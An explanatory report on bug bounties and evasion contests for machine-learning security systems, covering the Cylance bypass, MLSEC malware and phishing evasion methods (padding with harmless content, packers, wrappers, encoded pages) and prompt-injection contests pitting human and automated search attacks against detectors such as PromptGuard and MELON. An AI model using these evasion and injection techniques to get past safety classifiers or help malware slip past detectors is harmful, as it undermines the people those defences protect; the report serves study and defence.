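# Bug bounties and live hacking events as tests of AI-based security systems

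## What is tested, and how a bounty programme works

A bug bounty is a standing or time-limited offer to pay outsiders for valid reports of weaknesses in a product. In a live hacking event, invited hackers spend a few days attacking named targets for the same kind of payment, often with the owner's engineers in the room. Software companies have long used both to find programming mistakes. They and academic researchers now also use them to test security systems that rely on machine learning, such as malware and phishing filters, checks that distinguish people from bots or match a face to an identity document, and classifiers that screen a language model's inputs and outputs.

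The proposal for AI bounties dates from 2018, when Brundage, Avin and colleagues listed open questions in an appendix to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. They asked whether existing bounties would extend to AI, whether vendors should pay for AI-specific exploits, whether a government or charity might pay where a vendor would not, and what "patching" would mean for an AI system. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) traced vendors' policies through archived web pages. They found the first AI-related change in December 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bounty. Such changes became frequent only in 2023. Of the 264 AI vendors in the study, 40% ran a bounty, 36% had no channel for reports, and 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies.

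### Scores and thresholds

A detector labels an input (a file, page, message or request) as harmful or harmless. If it uses machine learning, developers train a model on labelled examples instead of writing the rule by hand. The model computes a score for each new input, say from 0 to 1, with higher scores for inputs that look more like the harmful examples. The owner picks a threshold, and the detector blocks inputs that score at or above it and lets the rest through.

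Take an invented mail filter that handles 10,000 messages a day, of which 100 are phishing and 9,900 are harmless. The owner tries two thresholds:

| Threshold | Phishing blocked (of 100) | Harmless mail blocked (of 9,900) | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 80 | 10 | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 95 | 198 | 2% |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that the detector wrongly blocks. Lowering the threshold stops 15 more attacks a day but also blocks 188 more legitimate messages. Because harmless mail far outnumbers phishing, even a 2% rate means that about two of every three messages blocked at the lower threshold are legitimate. Few offices would put up with that, so the owner will probably return the threshold to about 0.9. A phisher whose message scores 0.93 then needs to reduce the score only slightly to get through.

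### Evasion, and why it is not an ordinary bug

Evasion, or bypass, means changing a harmful input so that the detector lets it through while it still does its harm. A phisher who deletes the link from a message may get it past the filter, but the message no longer does any harm. Testers therefore need a function check, which tests that the altered input still does what the original did, such as running the malware or leading to the fake login page. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, that attack methods from continuous domains such as images tend to produce infeasible examples when researchers apply them to network traffic or phishing pages.

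Real attackers often use crude methods to evade AI-based security systems. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector's image classifier had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, which the phishers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images, with no sign of the optimisation methods common in the academic literature. The identity service ID.me counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people in the second half of 2020.

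An ordinary software bug can usually be traced to a particular mistake in the code, such as a missing permission check, and fixed by correcting it. Weaknesses in an AI-based detector seldom come from a single faulty line. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023), the report of a workshop of security, AI and legal specialists, traces them to the interaction of training data and training algorithm, which makes them hard to predict before training is complete. A repair may require expensive retraining, may worsen the model's performance on harmless inputs, and may not be feasible at all. Weaknesses can also be short-lived. An owner who retrains continually on new data may remove a bypass without knowing it existed, and a bypass that works on one locally tuned copy of a model may fail on another. It can also be unclear what counts as a vulnerability,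 since a person wearing sunglasses can defeat a face recogniser without attacking it.

The workshop's participants still did not think these differences large enough to justify separate processes for AI, and recommended extending the existing ones. Bounty programmes have mostly done that, with some difficulty over evasions, which have to be measured by how often they succeed rather than simply shown to exist, as an ordinary bug can be. At a threshold of 0.6, the invented filter misses five in every hundred phishing messages even when no attacker is trying to evade it, so one message getting through is weak evidence of a flaw. A method for altering the other 95 so that most of them get through would be a serious finding. To establish it, a tester has to measure the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts or test cases in which the attack reaches its goal.

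How hard it is to evade a detector depends on what the tester can see. A tester with white-box access can inspect the detector's parameters and training data, and calculate which changes will lower the score. With black-box access, the tester can only send inputs and see the outputs. Grey-box access falls in between, for instance when the tester knows the model's architecture but not its parameters. Black-box evasion is much easier if the detector returns its score, which shows whether each change helped, than if it returns only "blocked" or "allowed". Vassilev and colleagues report that recent techniques succeed in black-box settings with relatively few queries, typically under 1,000. Attackers can also train a substitute model, use their full access to it to develop an evasion, and then try that evasion on the real target. Researchers got past Proofpoint's email protection in much this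 way.

Black-box testing is closer to what criminals face. *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (2025), a paper on network intrusion detectors, dismisses white-box attacks on deployed systems as unrealistic. The argument for running them anyway is that they show what a worst-case adversary could do, while tests run only from the outside mainly measure how persistent the testers were.

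### Three findings that look alike

Programmes that advertise for "AI vulnerabilities" attract reports of different kinds of problem. OpenAI (2026) separates them more clearly than most in the rules of the Safety Bug Bounty that it opened in March. The programme accepts reports of people getting round OpenAI's anti-automation controls, which is evasion of a defence (an AI-based one if the controls use machine learning, which OpenAI does not specify). It sends reports of users reaching data or functions beyond their permissions to the older Security Bug Bounty. These are conventional software flaws, such as a missing permission check, in an AI product. It rejects jailbreaks that only make the model use rude language, which is unwanted output from a chatbot. Evasion is the subject here, and the other two are relevant only where programmes mix them in.

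Two attacks on language models can fall into more than one of these categories. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak is a single technique that works across a wide range of harmful requests. Indirect prompt injection means planting instructions in content that an AI agent will read, such as a web page or a file, to make it act against its user. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) distinguishes the two by whether the attacker prompts the model directly or reaches it through outside data. Either attack counts as evasion if it has to get past a detector. Many developers now protect their models with a safety classifier, a separate AI system that blocks harmful inputs or outputs, and some pay people to defeat it. A company may also run a filter that checks documents for planted instructions before its agent reads them. If there is no detector,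 a jailbreak shows only that the model's own training failed to make it refuse.

Bounty platforms classify AI flaws differently. YesWeHack's *Testing AI-powered systems at scale via Bug Bounty, part 2* (2026) groups prompt injection with other flaws in the "integration layer", where a model connects to tools and data, and puts jailbreaks and hallucinations under model behaviour. This grouping makes sense for a company deciding which specialists to hire, but because of it, readers cannot work out from a platform's total of AI findings how many detectors were evaded.

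### From scope to disclosure

To open a programme, the owner of the mail filter would first write the scope, which lists the targets and kinds of finding that the programme accepts and pays for. The bounty platform HackerOne, in its *AI Security Bounty Engagement Best Practices*, advises customers to list every component they want tested, including the services an AI system can reach, and to name what they will not reward, such as harmless hallucinations. For a detector, a usable scope would also have to specify the version, the threshold and the function check, or the owner and the researchers will argue about whether a garbled message that nobody would click on counts as phishing. Vendors' lists of exclusions can be long and often include jailbreaks.

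HackerOne recommends giving researchers a resettable copy of the system filled with dummy data, ready-made test accounts, looser rate limits, an overview of the architecture and a summary of existing safety controls. It also suggests freezing non-critical updates while the bounty runs, so that the system does not change during testing. These conditions help researchers find flaws, but they also give them advantages over an outside attacker, who faces the normal rate limits and has no overview of the architecture. A bypass found this way may make the live system look easier to beat than it is, while a failure to find one is more reassuring than it would be without this help.

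Programme rules limit the methods participants can use. Microsoft, for example, bars bounty participants from denial-of-service testing, automated testing that generates excessive traffic, and extracting model weights or training data. These restrictions are minor for someone hunting ordinary bugs, but black-box evasion may need hundreds of queries per success, so a traffic limit partly determines what participants can find.

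Researchers also want a safe harbour, a promise that the owner will not take legal action against them or restrict their accounts if they follow the rules. In the United States the main worry is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Musser and colleagues note that many attacks on AI systems may not involve the "unauthorized access" on which much of that law depends, though a provision against causing damage could still apply. The Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would no longer seek charges over good-faith security research. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research."

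To fill the gap, HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe-harbour text in January. Organisations that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith research, to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and to support researchers if third parties pursue claims over authorised work. The text covers only systems that the adopter owns or controls, so it is unclear whether it covers a filter built on a model rented from another company. HackerOne says that safe harbour does not protect, for example, research done for extortion. In Piao and colleagues' sample, 67% of the policies that mentioned AI had some safe-harbour clause, compared with 18% of the rest.

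A researcher who finds a bypass then submits a report. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found forms with 7 to 53 fields. Developers told them they need to know the model, its version, the access channel and the location to fix a problem, but most forms cover only the model's name or leave the rest to free text. These details matter more than usual for an evasion because the same input may get past one version but not the next.

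Triage is the checking, de-duplicating and ranking of incoming reports. When an attack works only some of the time, checking it requires a rule about how often it must succeed. OpenAI requires attacks that hijack agents to work at least 50% of the time. This excludes flukes, but it also excludes an attack that works one time in five, which would still be useful to a criminal who can send a thousand messages. De-duplication is difficult because two reports with different wording may exploit the same weakness, and it is not obvious whether the owner is then paying for one finding or two. YesWeHack, which sells triage and so has reason to stress its difficulty, says that analysts need specific competence to distinguish a cosmetic guardrail bypass from an exploitable injection path.

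Bounties normally pay more for more severe flaws. HackerOne suggests minimums ranging from $250 for a low-severity report to $5,000 for a critical one, or from $500 to $10,000 where earlier testing has removed the easy-to-find flaws. Google's top base reward for AI flaws is $20,000, which multipliers can raise to $30,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. Piao and colleagues found 33 bounties with public prices for AI vulnerabilities. Twenty used the same price table as for other bugs, nine paid more than for most bugs of similar severity, and four paid less.

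After a flaw is reported, the system's owner may or may not repair it. The owner of the mail filter can block the reported message, retrain the model, add a second check, or lower the threshold and accept losing some legitimate mail. Musser and colleagues expect that when a full fix is impossible, owners will more often keep a system with known weaknesses online and try to limit the damage.

The last step is disclosure. Nine of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues examined allow people who report flaws to publish their findings, usually after negotiating the timing. Anthropic's terms, as quoted by CyberScoop, ask researchers to coordinate the publication date with the company. Companies that receive reports do not by default pass them on to other companies, so someone who finds a trick that works on five vendors' models has to file five reports, on five different forms.

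### Standing bounties, prize contests and live events

A standing bounty has no end date. Anyone who accepts the rules can usually take part, with the same access as the product's customers, and the owner pays for each valid report. Google's programme is one example. By October 2025, it and its predecessor had paid more than $430,000 for flaws in AI products, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*.

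A prize contest has a deadline, a fixed target and a definition of winning. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which took applications from April 23 to June 22, offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got the model to answer five biology safety questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation. Any reward for partial success was at OpenAI's discretion. OpenAI vetted the entrants and required them to keep their prompts and findings secret. Academic contests, including those on malware detectors, tend to publish far more.

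Live hacking events are the shortest and most selective kind of bounty programme. *Live Hacking Events*, a post on HackerOne's site signed "luke", describes the usual pattern as two weeks of preparation followed by two or three days together in one city. HackerOne invites between 30 and somewhat over 100 researchers to each event, chosen largely by past earnings, reputation on the platform and fit with the targets. Customers may name up to five of them. Microsoft limited its spring 2026 event at its Redmond campus to 45 participants. Microsoft pays for each valid report at the product's ordinary bounty rates and buys participants economy-class plane tickets.

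## Contests on malware and phishing detectors

The Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition (MLSEC) was an annual prize contest held from 2019 to 2022. Outsiders altered working malware, and in later years phishing pages and photographs of faces, to get them past detectors that relied on machine learning. The organisers usually made publication a condition of winning, so entrants left detailed accounts of which methods worked and where the contest itself went wrong.

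### The Cylance bypass

Three weeks before the first edition opened, Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of the Sydney firm Skylight Cyber showed how easily an outsider could defeat CylancePROTECT, a commercial antivirus product that used a neural network to classify programs. They found that a file's score depended heavily on the text strings in it, and that files resembling one video game scored as much safer. When they added strings from the game to malicious files, the product failed to block most of them. SC Media reported that Cylance's programmers had whitelisted some of the game's files, so the weakness may have come from an attempt to keep the product from blocking a harmless game.

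Estimates of the bypass's success rate differ. In SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, the researchers who found it say it worked on all of the top ten malware for May 2019 and close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. CERT Coordination Center's vulnerability note, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), gives a reported rate of about 85% and Cylance's figure of 50%. Even at 50%, an attacker would need little effort, because the method did not require rewriting the malware.

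No bounty or contest was involved. Ashkenazy told SearchSecurity that the analysis, the bypass and the write-up took about a week, and that the pair published without contacting Cylance because they "did not consider this to be a software vulnerability". Cylance said it was one, and within three days announced a fix that added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when some features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center expected that attackers could still evade detection by manipulating the remaining features, and advised customers to add other layers of detection.

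The episode embarrassed vendors who had sold machine learning as a complete defence. The antivirus company ESET, in *Evading machine learning detection in a cyber-secure world*, wrote that "many delusions of grandeur" had collapsed. The episode drew attention to the contest but did not cause it. MRG Effitas' *Machine learning evasion contest* dates the idea to October 2018, when Hyrum Anderson of the security company Endgame proposed it after a talk at an antivirus-testing conference.

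### The first edition

In 2019, Endgame supplied the target models, the testing firm MRG Effitas built the submission site, and VMRay provided a sandbox, an isolated machine that runs a program and records what it does. Entrants received 50 working malicious programs for Windows and had to alter them to evade three detectors while still working. They had white-box access to the detectors, including the source code and trained parameters. Each file earned one point for every detector it evaded, for a maximum of 150, and the prize was a graphics card.

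All three detectors were static models, which examine a file without running it. MalConv was a neural network that read the file's raw bytes. The second had the same structure, but its designers constrained it to count only evidence that a file was harmful, so harmless-looking content could not offset that evidence. The third was a set of decision trees that used features extracted from the file, such as header fields, imported functions and strings. The developers trained all three on EMBER 2018, a public dataset describing 1 million files.

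The organisers adjusted the thresholds so that every model caught all 50 original files, which greatly increased false positives. In Elastic's *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition* (Elastic absorbed Endgame that autumn), they reported a false positive rate below 0.5% for the decision trees and above 50% for the two neural networks. In *Shallow Security*, Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues (2019) tested the models on 448 programs from a clean Windows installation. MalConv blocked 71% of them, its constrained variant blocked 88%, and the decision trees blocked none.

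At those settings, the two neural networks blocked most harmless programs, so no company could have used them. Entrants still got all 50 malicious files past both. This result is worse for the models than the score alone suggests, because a detector that blocks so many harmless programs should at least be hard to evade.

About 70 people registered, and 11 evaded at least one model. William Fleshman was the first to reach 150 points, on August 28, and another contestant did so a few hours later. SECRET, a research group at Brazil's Federal University of Paraná to which Ceschin and Botacin belonged, also evaded every model and took second place. Later editions changed both the targets and what entrants could see of them:

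| Edition and track | Targets | What entrants could see | Maximum score | Winning result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, malware | 3 models | Code and parameters | 150 (50 files, 3 models) | 150 |
| 2020, malware | 3 models, 2 of them built by entrants | "Harmful" or "harmless"; one model was public | 150 (50 files, 3 models) | 150, with 741 queries |
| 2021, malware | 6 models built by entrants | "Harmful" or "harmless" | 300 (50 files, 6 models) | 196, with 600 queries |
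| 2021, phishing | 7 models | The score | 70 (10 pages, 7 models) | 70, with 320 queries |

### Checking that the malware still worked

Changing a single byte of a program may stop it from running, as Elastic reminded researchers used to working with images. To check that each altered file still worked, the organisers therefore ran it in VMRay's sandbox and compared the traces it left with those of the original. Security analysts call such traces, such as the files a program creates or the servers it contacts, indicators of compromise. An altered file scored only if its indicators matched the original's.

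The check caught many failures. MRG Effitas found that adding sections to certain malicious files made them useless, and that compressing them worked for some but not others.

The competition also had faults. During the first edition the system marked valid files as invalid and invalid ones as valid, and some entrants believed for days that they had reached the maximum score. In 2020 an error briefly produced the wrong winner. Ryan Reeves overtook SECRET in the last hours, and the organisers concluded that he had won because he had used fewer queries. When he sent in his methods, they discovered that the system had accepted every file as working for the final five days, including files that crashed, and SECRET regained first place. CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* (2020) traces the error to a repair of a smaller one. The blogger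 who came second had counted 84 successes before the correction, according to Embrace The Red's *Participating in the Microsoft Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition*, while the winners' paper lists 47 for second place.

Honest failures were also hard to interpret. In 2021, the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky altered enough files to earn about 180 points, which would have put it second. Because of technical problems at the contest, its team tested the files on its own machines, which differed from the official sandbox. Some of the files then failed in the sandbox, and Kaspersky finished sixth. A failed check may mean that the malware was broken, or only that it behaved differently on one machine.

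The organisers reduced this problem by choosing malware that left the same traces each time it ran. That made comparison easier but excluded programs whose behaviour naturally varies. SECRET (2021) proposed comparing the proportion of traces that matched and awarding partial points, on the grounds that real malware often works in several steps and can still infect a machine if one of them fails. A match shows only that the altered file did what the sandbox recorded, so a function that the original never used there could be broken without anyone noticing.

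### Which changes worked

Entrants succeeded with a few old techniques. VMRay listed three for 2019: adding random data to a file, adding content from harmless Windows files, and compressing or encrypting the file with a tool called a packer. SECRET relied on a fourth, wrapping the malware inside a new program.

Added content works because Windows ignores surplus data when it runs a program, but a model that reads the whole file includes those data in its score. With enough harmless material, the suspicious part becomes a small share of what the model measures. The random data that Ceschin and colleagues appended affected MalConv most and the decision trees least. Text from harmless programs was more effective and, in sufficient quantity, affected all three models, including the one designed so that harmless content would not count in a file's favour. Replacing values in the file header was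 much less effective, succeeding only six times across all the models.

A packer hides a program's original content by compressing or encrypting it and adding a small routine that restores it in memory. A static model cannot read the packed part, so it classifies the file by its outer layer. Harmless software uses packers too, but some models had learned to treat packing as a sign of malware. On one set of unpacked files from a malware repository, the decision trees flagged 67%. After Ceschin and colleagues packed the same files with a common tool, the trees flagged 88%. When MRG Effitas packed the ordinary Windows calculator, at least one machine-learning engine reported it as malicious. The choice of packer therefore matters to an attacker, since a common one can make detection more likely.

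A wrapper, or dropper, is a new program that carries malware inside it and releases the malware when run. The detector scans the wrapper, which can look like any other small program. Blocking everything built this way would also block ordinary software installers, which carry compressed programs inside them. ESET made the same point about self-extracting archives and recommended unpacking files before a model examines them.

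The changes also somewhat reduced detection by products that nobody in the contest had targeted. CUJO AI submitted ten of the 2020 files to VirusTotal, a service that scans a file with many antivirus engines. On average, 79% of the engines detected the originals and 62% detected the winner's versions. Putting the originals in an ordinary self-extracting archive reduced detection to 53%, so the winning technique was less effective against these engines than a widely available tool. In a similar test by SECRET a year later, detection fell from 73% to 49%. VirusTotal's scans may leave out protections that act only when a program runs, so these figures probably overstate how much of the malware would have succeeded on a protected computer.

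### Defenders join in

By 2020 Anderson had moved to Microsoft and his co-founder, Zoltan Balazs, to CUJO AI, which makes security software for internet providers. Their new employers took over the contest, with VMRay and MRG Effitas still helping. Microsoft (2020) announced that entrants could now submit their own detectors and that attackers would now have black-box access, learning only whether a detector labelled a file harmful or harmless. The winner of each track received $2,500 in credit for Microsoft's cloud service. If two attackers tied, the one with fewer queries won.

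Each detector had to block fewer than 1% of harmless files, miss fewer than 10% of malicious ones and answer within five seconds. The limit on false positives fixed the worst flaw of the first edition, in which a detector could catch all the malware by blocking nearly every file. Only two teams submitted a valid detector. CUJO AI had expected more, but acknowledged that it was asking volunteers for something that companies normally sell.

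Erwin Quiring and four colleagues at the Technical University of Braunschweig won the defender track with PEberus, which they described in *Against All Odds* (2020). It combined three kinds of defence. The first addressed what they called the semantic gap, the difference between what a detector reads in a file and what Windows does with it. Attackers can exploit that gap by adding content to the file. The second used several different classification models, so that a file changed to evade one might still trigger another. The third was stateful. It took earlier submissions into account, making it easier to recognise an attacker who keeps sending small variations of the same file.

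PEberus won the track because it performed better than the other two detectors against the attackers' altered files. The attackers were independent entrants who wanted to win, so the comparison is more convincing than a test in which designers attack their own system. However, the sample was small. About 60 people registered, only five evaded any model with a working file, and one team produced most of the successes.

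That team was SECRET, and all 50 of its files got past PEberus. *No Need to Teach New Tricks to Old Malware* (Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues, 2020) describes how. The team first tried the added content that had worked the year before. This earned 44 points: 36 against the organisers' public model, eight against the team's own detector, and none against PEberus. A wrapper then defeated the public model completely. To get past their own detector, the team made the wrapper resemble a harmless Windows program. PEberus still caught more than half of the files, apparently because it could recognise parts of the malware inside the wrapper. The team then encoded the wrapper's contents, and PEberus no longer caught any of the files.

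The whole attack took 741 queries, or fewer than five per success. Ceschin and colleagues suggest that five attempts might not trigger an alarm in a real network. They had an advantage over ordinary criminals because they had built one of the three targets and had encountered another the year before. CUJO AI advised future entrants that submitting a detector would improve their chances as attackers.

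PEberus placed first in the track and stopped every file that relied on SECRET's first approach. It would have helped a company that faces many attackers of ordinary skill a good deal, but it would only have delayed a skilled and patient team.

Ceschin and colleagues retrained their own detector after adding 594 altered files from the 2019 contest to its training data. The new version caught all of their 2020 files, which the old one had missed entirely, but its false positive rate rose from 0.1% to 78.54%. The altered malware shared so many features with harmless software that the model could no longer separate the two. Retraining may not always fail this way, since they tested only one kind of model and used only clean Windows programs as the harmless set. But a report of evasions caught after a repair is of little use without the new false positive rate.

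### How a detector that blocked almost everything won

The third edition drew more than 120 registrations and six qualifying detectors. Its organisers made the attackers' task harder by choosing more varied file types and by banning wrappers that write the original malware to disk. SECRET objected that such limits were unrealistic because real attackers do whatever is easiest, but accepted the organisers' reply that an antivirus program would detect the original as soon as it reached the disk.

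The team switched to a wrapper that ran the malware from memory. This failed for some files, such as those that start a second copy of themselves from disk. For the first time in the malware track, nobody got a perfect score. SECRET won again with 196 of 300 points, ahead of Alejandro Mosquera with 167. It used 600 queries, equivalent to sending about 100 files to each of six models, and achieved roughly two evasions per file.

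CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC* (2021) reports that attackers evaded the best detectors less than 0.2% of the time across almost 90,000 submissions. This rate is a poor guide to how often a skilled attacker would succeed, because repeated failures by a few entrants dominate it. On the partial scoreboard that SECRET published, one entrant had made 55,701 of about 87,000 queries and earned 114 points. Without that entrant, the evasion rate would be much higher for the same detectors.

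SECRET also won the defender track. Its detector let through 162 altered files, compared with 193 for the runner-up and 1,840 for the weakest. The team had tuned it to be very aggressive. They reported that, in their own tests, it had a low false positive rate only on programs from a fresh Windows installation and labelled almost everything else as malware. It still passed the organisers' 1% false positive test. Kaspersky confirmed the problem by sending the six detectors ordinary programs such as Notepad, Paint and 7-Zip. Several detectors often labelled clean programs as malicious, and SECRET's did so for most of those Kaspersky tried.

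Kaspersky said this happened because the organisers' hidden test set contained too few kinds of harmless software, and because contestants and organisers had probably both drawn on EMBER. Both teams recommended a more varied test set. SECRET also suggested letting attackers submit harmless files that a detector wrongly blocks, which would have penalised over-aggressive tuning.

Far more engineering had gone into the function check than into the test on harmless files, which weakened the defender track. A 1% limit on false positives can reflect the problems they cause only if the harmless test files resemble the ones people use.

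### Phishing pages

CUJO AI added a phishing track in 2021 because editing a web page takes less specialised knowledge than editing a compiled program. Entrants received ten artificial phishing pages and had to alter each one so that all seven models scored it below 0.1. CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021) explains that the seven were versions of one model. In each successive version, the designers limited the range of more features so that extreme values could not fool it. A screenshot comparison checked that each altered page still looked exactly like the original in Chrome.

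Nine participants entered, and four achieved the maximum score of 70. The winner, a Kaspersky team, needed 320 queries, enough for fewer than five complete submissions at 70 queries each. The next two needed 343 and 608. CUJO AI's own testers, who knew something about the system's internals, had needed about 5,000.

Because so few queries were available, Kaspersky's team dropped its plan to train substitute models and relied on its analysts' knowledge of real phishing. The detectors analyzed a page's source code, while a victim sees the page after the browser has processed that code. The team therefore encoded the real page and hid it among passages of ordinary prose, and the browser restored it on loading. The third-place entrant, working separately, also hid an encoded copy of the page inside harmless content, as CUJO AI's own testers had done.

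The result may reflect weaknesses in these models more than in phishing filters generally. Before attacking, Kaspersky submitted clean pages, including some from Wikipedia, and four of the seven models scored them well above 0.1, rating them as more suspicious than the winning phishing page. Kaspersky added that working products do not rely on a page's source code alone. The screenshot comparison tested whether a page looked right, not whether a stolen password would reach the attacker. It also rejected one approach over slight differences in how the page displayed.

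### How close the contests came to real attacks

Several entrants thought the contest more academic than realistic. They had to alter compiled programs, whereas malware writers have the source code and can rebuild their programs. Elastic conceded that real evasion more often involves changing the source code or how it is compiled. Jakub Debski, ESET's chief product officer and a leading scorer in 2019, considered attacking the software that extracts features from a file, but dropped the idea because it suited an attacker better than a contestant. ESET observed that criminals have no such constraints. Its account also implies that the 2019 rules excluded wrappers, although SECRET scored 150 with one that year.

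These restrictions made the contest harder than a real attack, but other features made it easier. Entrants faced static models with no signature scanner or behaviour monitoring behind them, failed attempts counted against them only in a tie, and in 2020 the organisers recommended some of the techniques that succeeded. Because the contest was harder in some ways and easier in others, nobody can convert a contest score into the chance that a real attack would get past a real product.

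Elastic, one of the organisers, argued that hiding a detector's workings does not make it secure, and that defenders benefit from learning which changes to a program leave its function intact. Academic work on evasion had concentrated on images, where preserving function is rarely a concern. Microsoft, another organiser, hoped to introduce researchers who had fooled image classifiers to the constraints of malware. It promoted the next edition mainly as education, citing its own survey, in which 25 of 28 organisations lacked the right tools to secure their AI systems.

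The contests closely resembled real attacks in their use of simple tactics. Entrants in 2019 had white-box access and could have calculated the most effective changes mathematically, as researchers do in academic papers, but the leading accounts describe added content, packers and wrappers. Kaspersky did try the mathematical approach in 2021, training a neural network on EMBER and calculating changes that lowered that network's score. The altered files also fooled other models the team had trained on the same data, but five of the six contest detectors still caught them. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, a later paper by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues from academia and industry, cites abundant evidence that actual attackers use simple tactics.

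Participants in a bounty programme are also likely to use simple tactics, because these need few queries and no access to the model. The contests suggest that an owner who tests a detector only against published attack algorithms would miss the attacks it is most likely to face.

### After the malware tracks

The organisers dropped both malware tracks in 2022. Adversa AI, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, joined them and built a face recognition track. CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2022* (2022) describes a harder phishing track. Some of the track's models now examined the page after the browser had processed it, and the encoding that had won the year before stopped working. Biagio Montaruli won without making the most queries.

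In the face track, entrants altered photographs of ten celebrities so that a model would recognise each celebrity as each of the other nine. CUJO AI's *Call for Contestants to Compete in the Annual Machine Learning Security Evasion* (2022) had offered points only for altered faces that looked identical to the originals. However, the scoreboard counted only the model's confidence in the false identity, and the organisers displayed similarity just for information. This removed the function check, so an image that no longer looked much like the original person could still score, although a human guard would have noticed the change. The organisers also removed the limits on queries, and the face track received 891,640 requests.

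Many critics of static models had recommended running a program and judging its behaviour, and later research tested this defence. *Tarallo* attacked two neural networks that classify malware by its recorded behaviour. It altered real programs, reran them in a sandbox and found that they could still evade detection, with either white-box or black-box access to the models. Behaviour monitoring counters wrappers, because the malware has to act at some point, but the model that interprets the behaviour can also be evaded.

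Malware contests resumed with different targets. A competition on robust Android malware detection, held with the SaTML machine-learning security conference in 2025, tested submitted detectors against deliberately altered apps and against the gradual change of malware over time. Public data also improved that year with EMBER2024, a successor to the dataset behind most of the MLSEC models. It covers six file formats and includes malicious files that antivirus products at first failed to detect. Developers can use it to test a detector against evasive malware that criminals actually distributed, which MLSEC entrants could only imitate. The older MLSEC scores come from models trained largely on files from 2017 and 2018, and are not detection rates for products on sale in 2026.

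## Contests on prompt-injection defences, and people compared with automated attacks

When AI agents began to read email and web pages for their users, contest organisers turned to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in what an agent reads. Checking that such an attack works is simpler than it was for malware, because a program can search the agent's log for the action the attacker wanted, such as sending an email or deleting a file. Some contests place a detector between the planted text and the agent, while others test only the agent's own training.

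Developers can now also use software to write prompt-injection attacks, so anyone paying for a contest has to ask whether human entrants find attacks the software would miss.

### The same defences, attacked by people and by software

The closest thing to a controlled comparison is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025), which tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Developers often test such defences by replaying a fixed set of known attacks, and most of the 12 had reported attack success rates near zero. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, instead adapted its attacks to each defence.

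Four of the 12 defences were detectors that scan text for planted instructions: Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. Three relied on how the prompt was written. Spotlighting, for example, uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Three more trained the model on examples of attacks. The other two depended on a secret that the attacker should not know. One of them, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, planted text probably caused it.

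The team chose for each defence the automated attacks it expected to work best. An attack trained by reinforcement learning succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks. For prompt injection the main tool was a search attack, in which one language model proposes variations on earlier attempts, another scores them from 1 to 10, and the program builds on the promising ones for up to 800 queries. It ran on 80 cases from AgentDojo, a public test suite of simulated office and travel tasks. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, the results were:

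| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded | Search attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% |

PIGuard and MELON were perfect against the fixed attack. PIGuard also held up best against the search attack, but with it the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks as it did without a defence. PromptGuard left the agent almost as useful as before but stopped very few attacks. The owner of a mail filter faces the same trade-off when choosing a threshold.

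The search attack was helped by receiving each detector's confidence score, which outsiders rarely get, as well as its verdict. It was less successful against GPT-5 Mini, a more robust agent, with success rates from 47% to 81% depending on the defence.

To test human attackers, two team members from HackAPrompt, which runs prompt-hacking contests, organised an online competition with more than 500 entrants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Entrants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it processed their text, but the organisers did not tell them which model it used or whether a defence was in place. Prizes ranged from $8,000 for the highest scorer to $250 for seventh place. The shortest successful attack on each challenge earned $200, which another entrant could take over by finding a shorter one.

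A contest entrant's attack counted only if the agent completed both the attacker's task and the user's, whereas an automated attack had to achieve only the attacker's task. In the headline results, Nasr and colleagues applied the looser condition to human attacks too. This makes the totals comparable, although the entrants had been working toward the harder goal.

People and the search attack faced the same target in 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search attack succeeded in 69% of them. These figures overstate the difference, because the human figure counts a success by any of up to several hundred entrants per scenario, while the search attack ran once on each without restarting. Its results vary a good deal between runs, so repeated runs would probably have raised its score.

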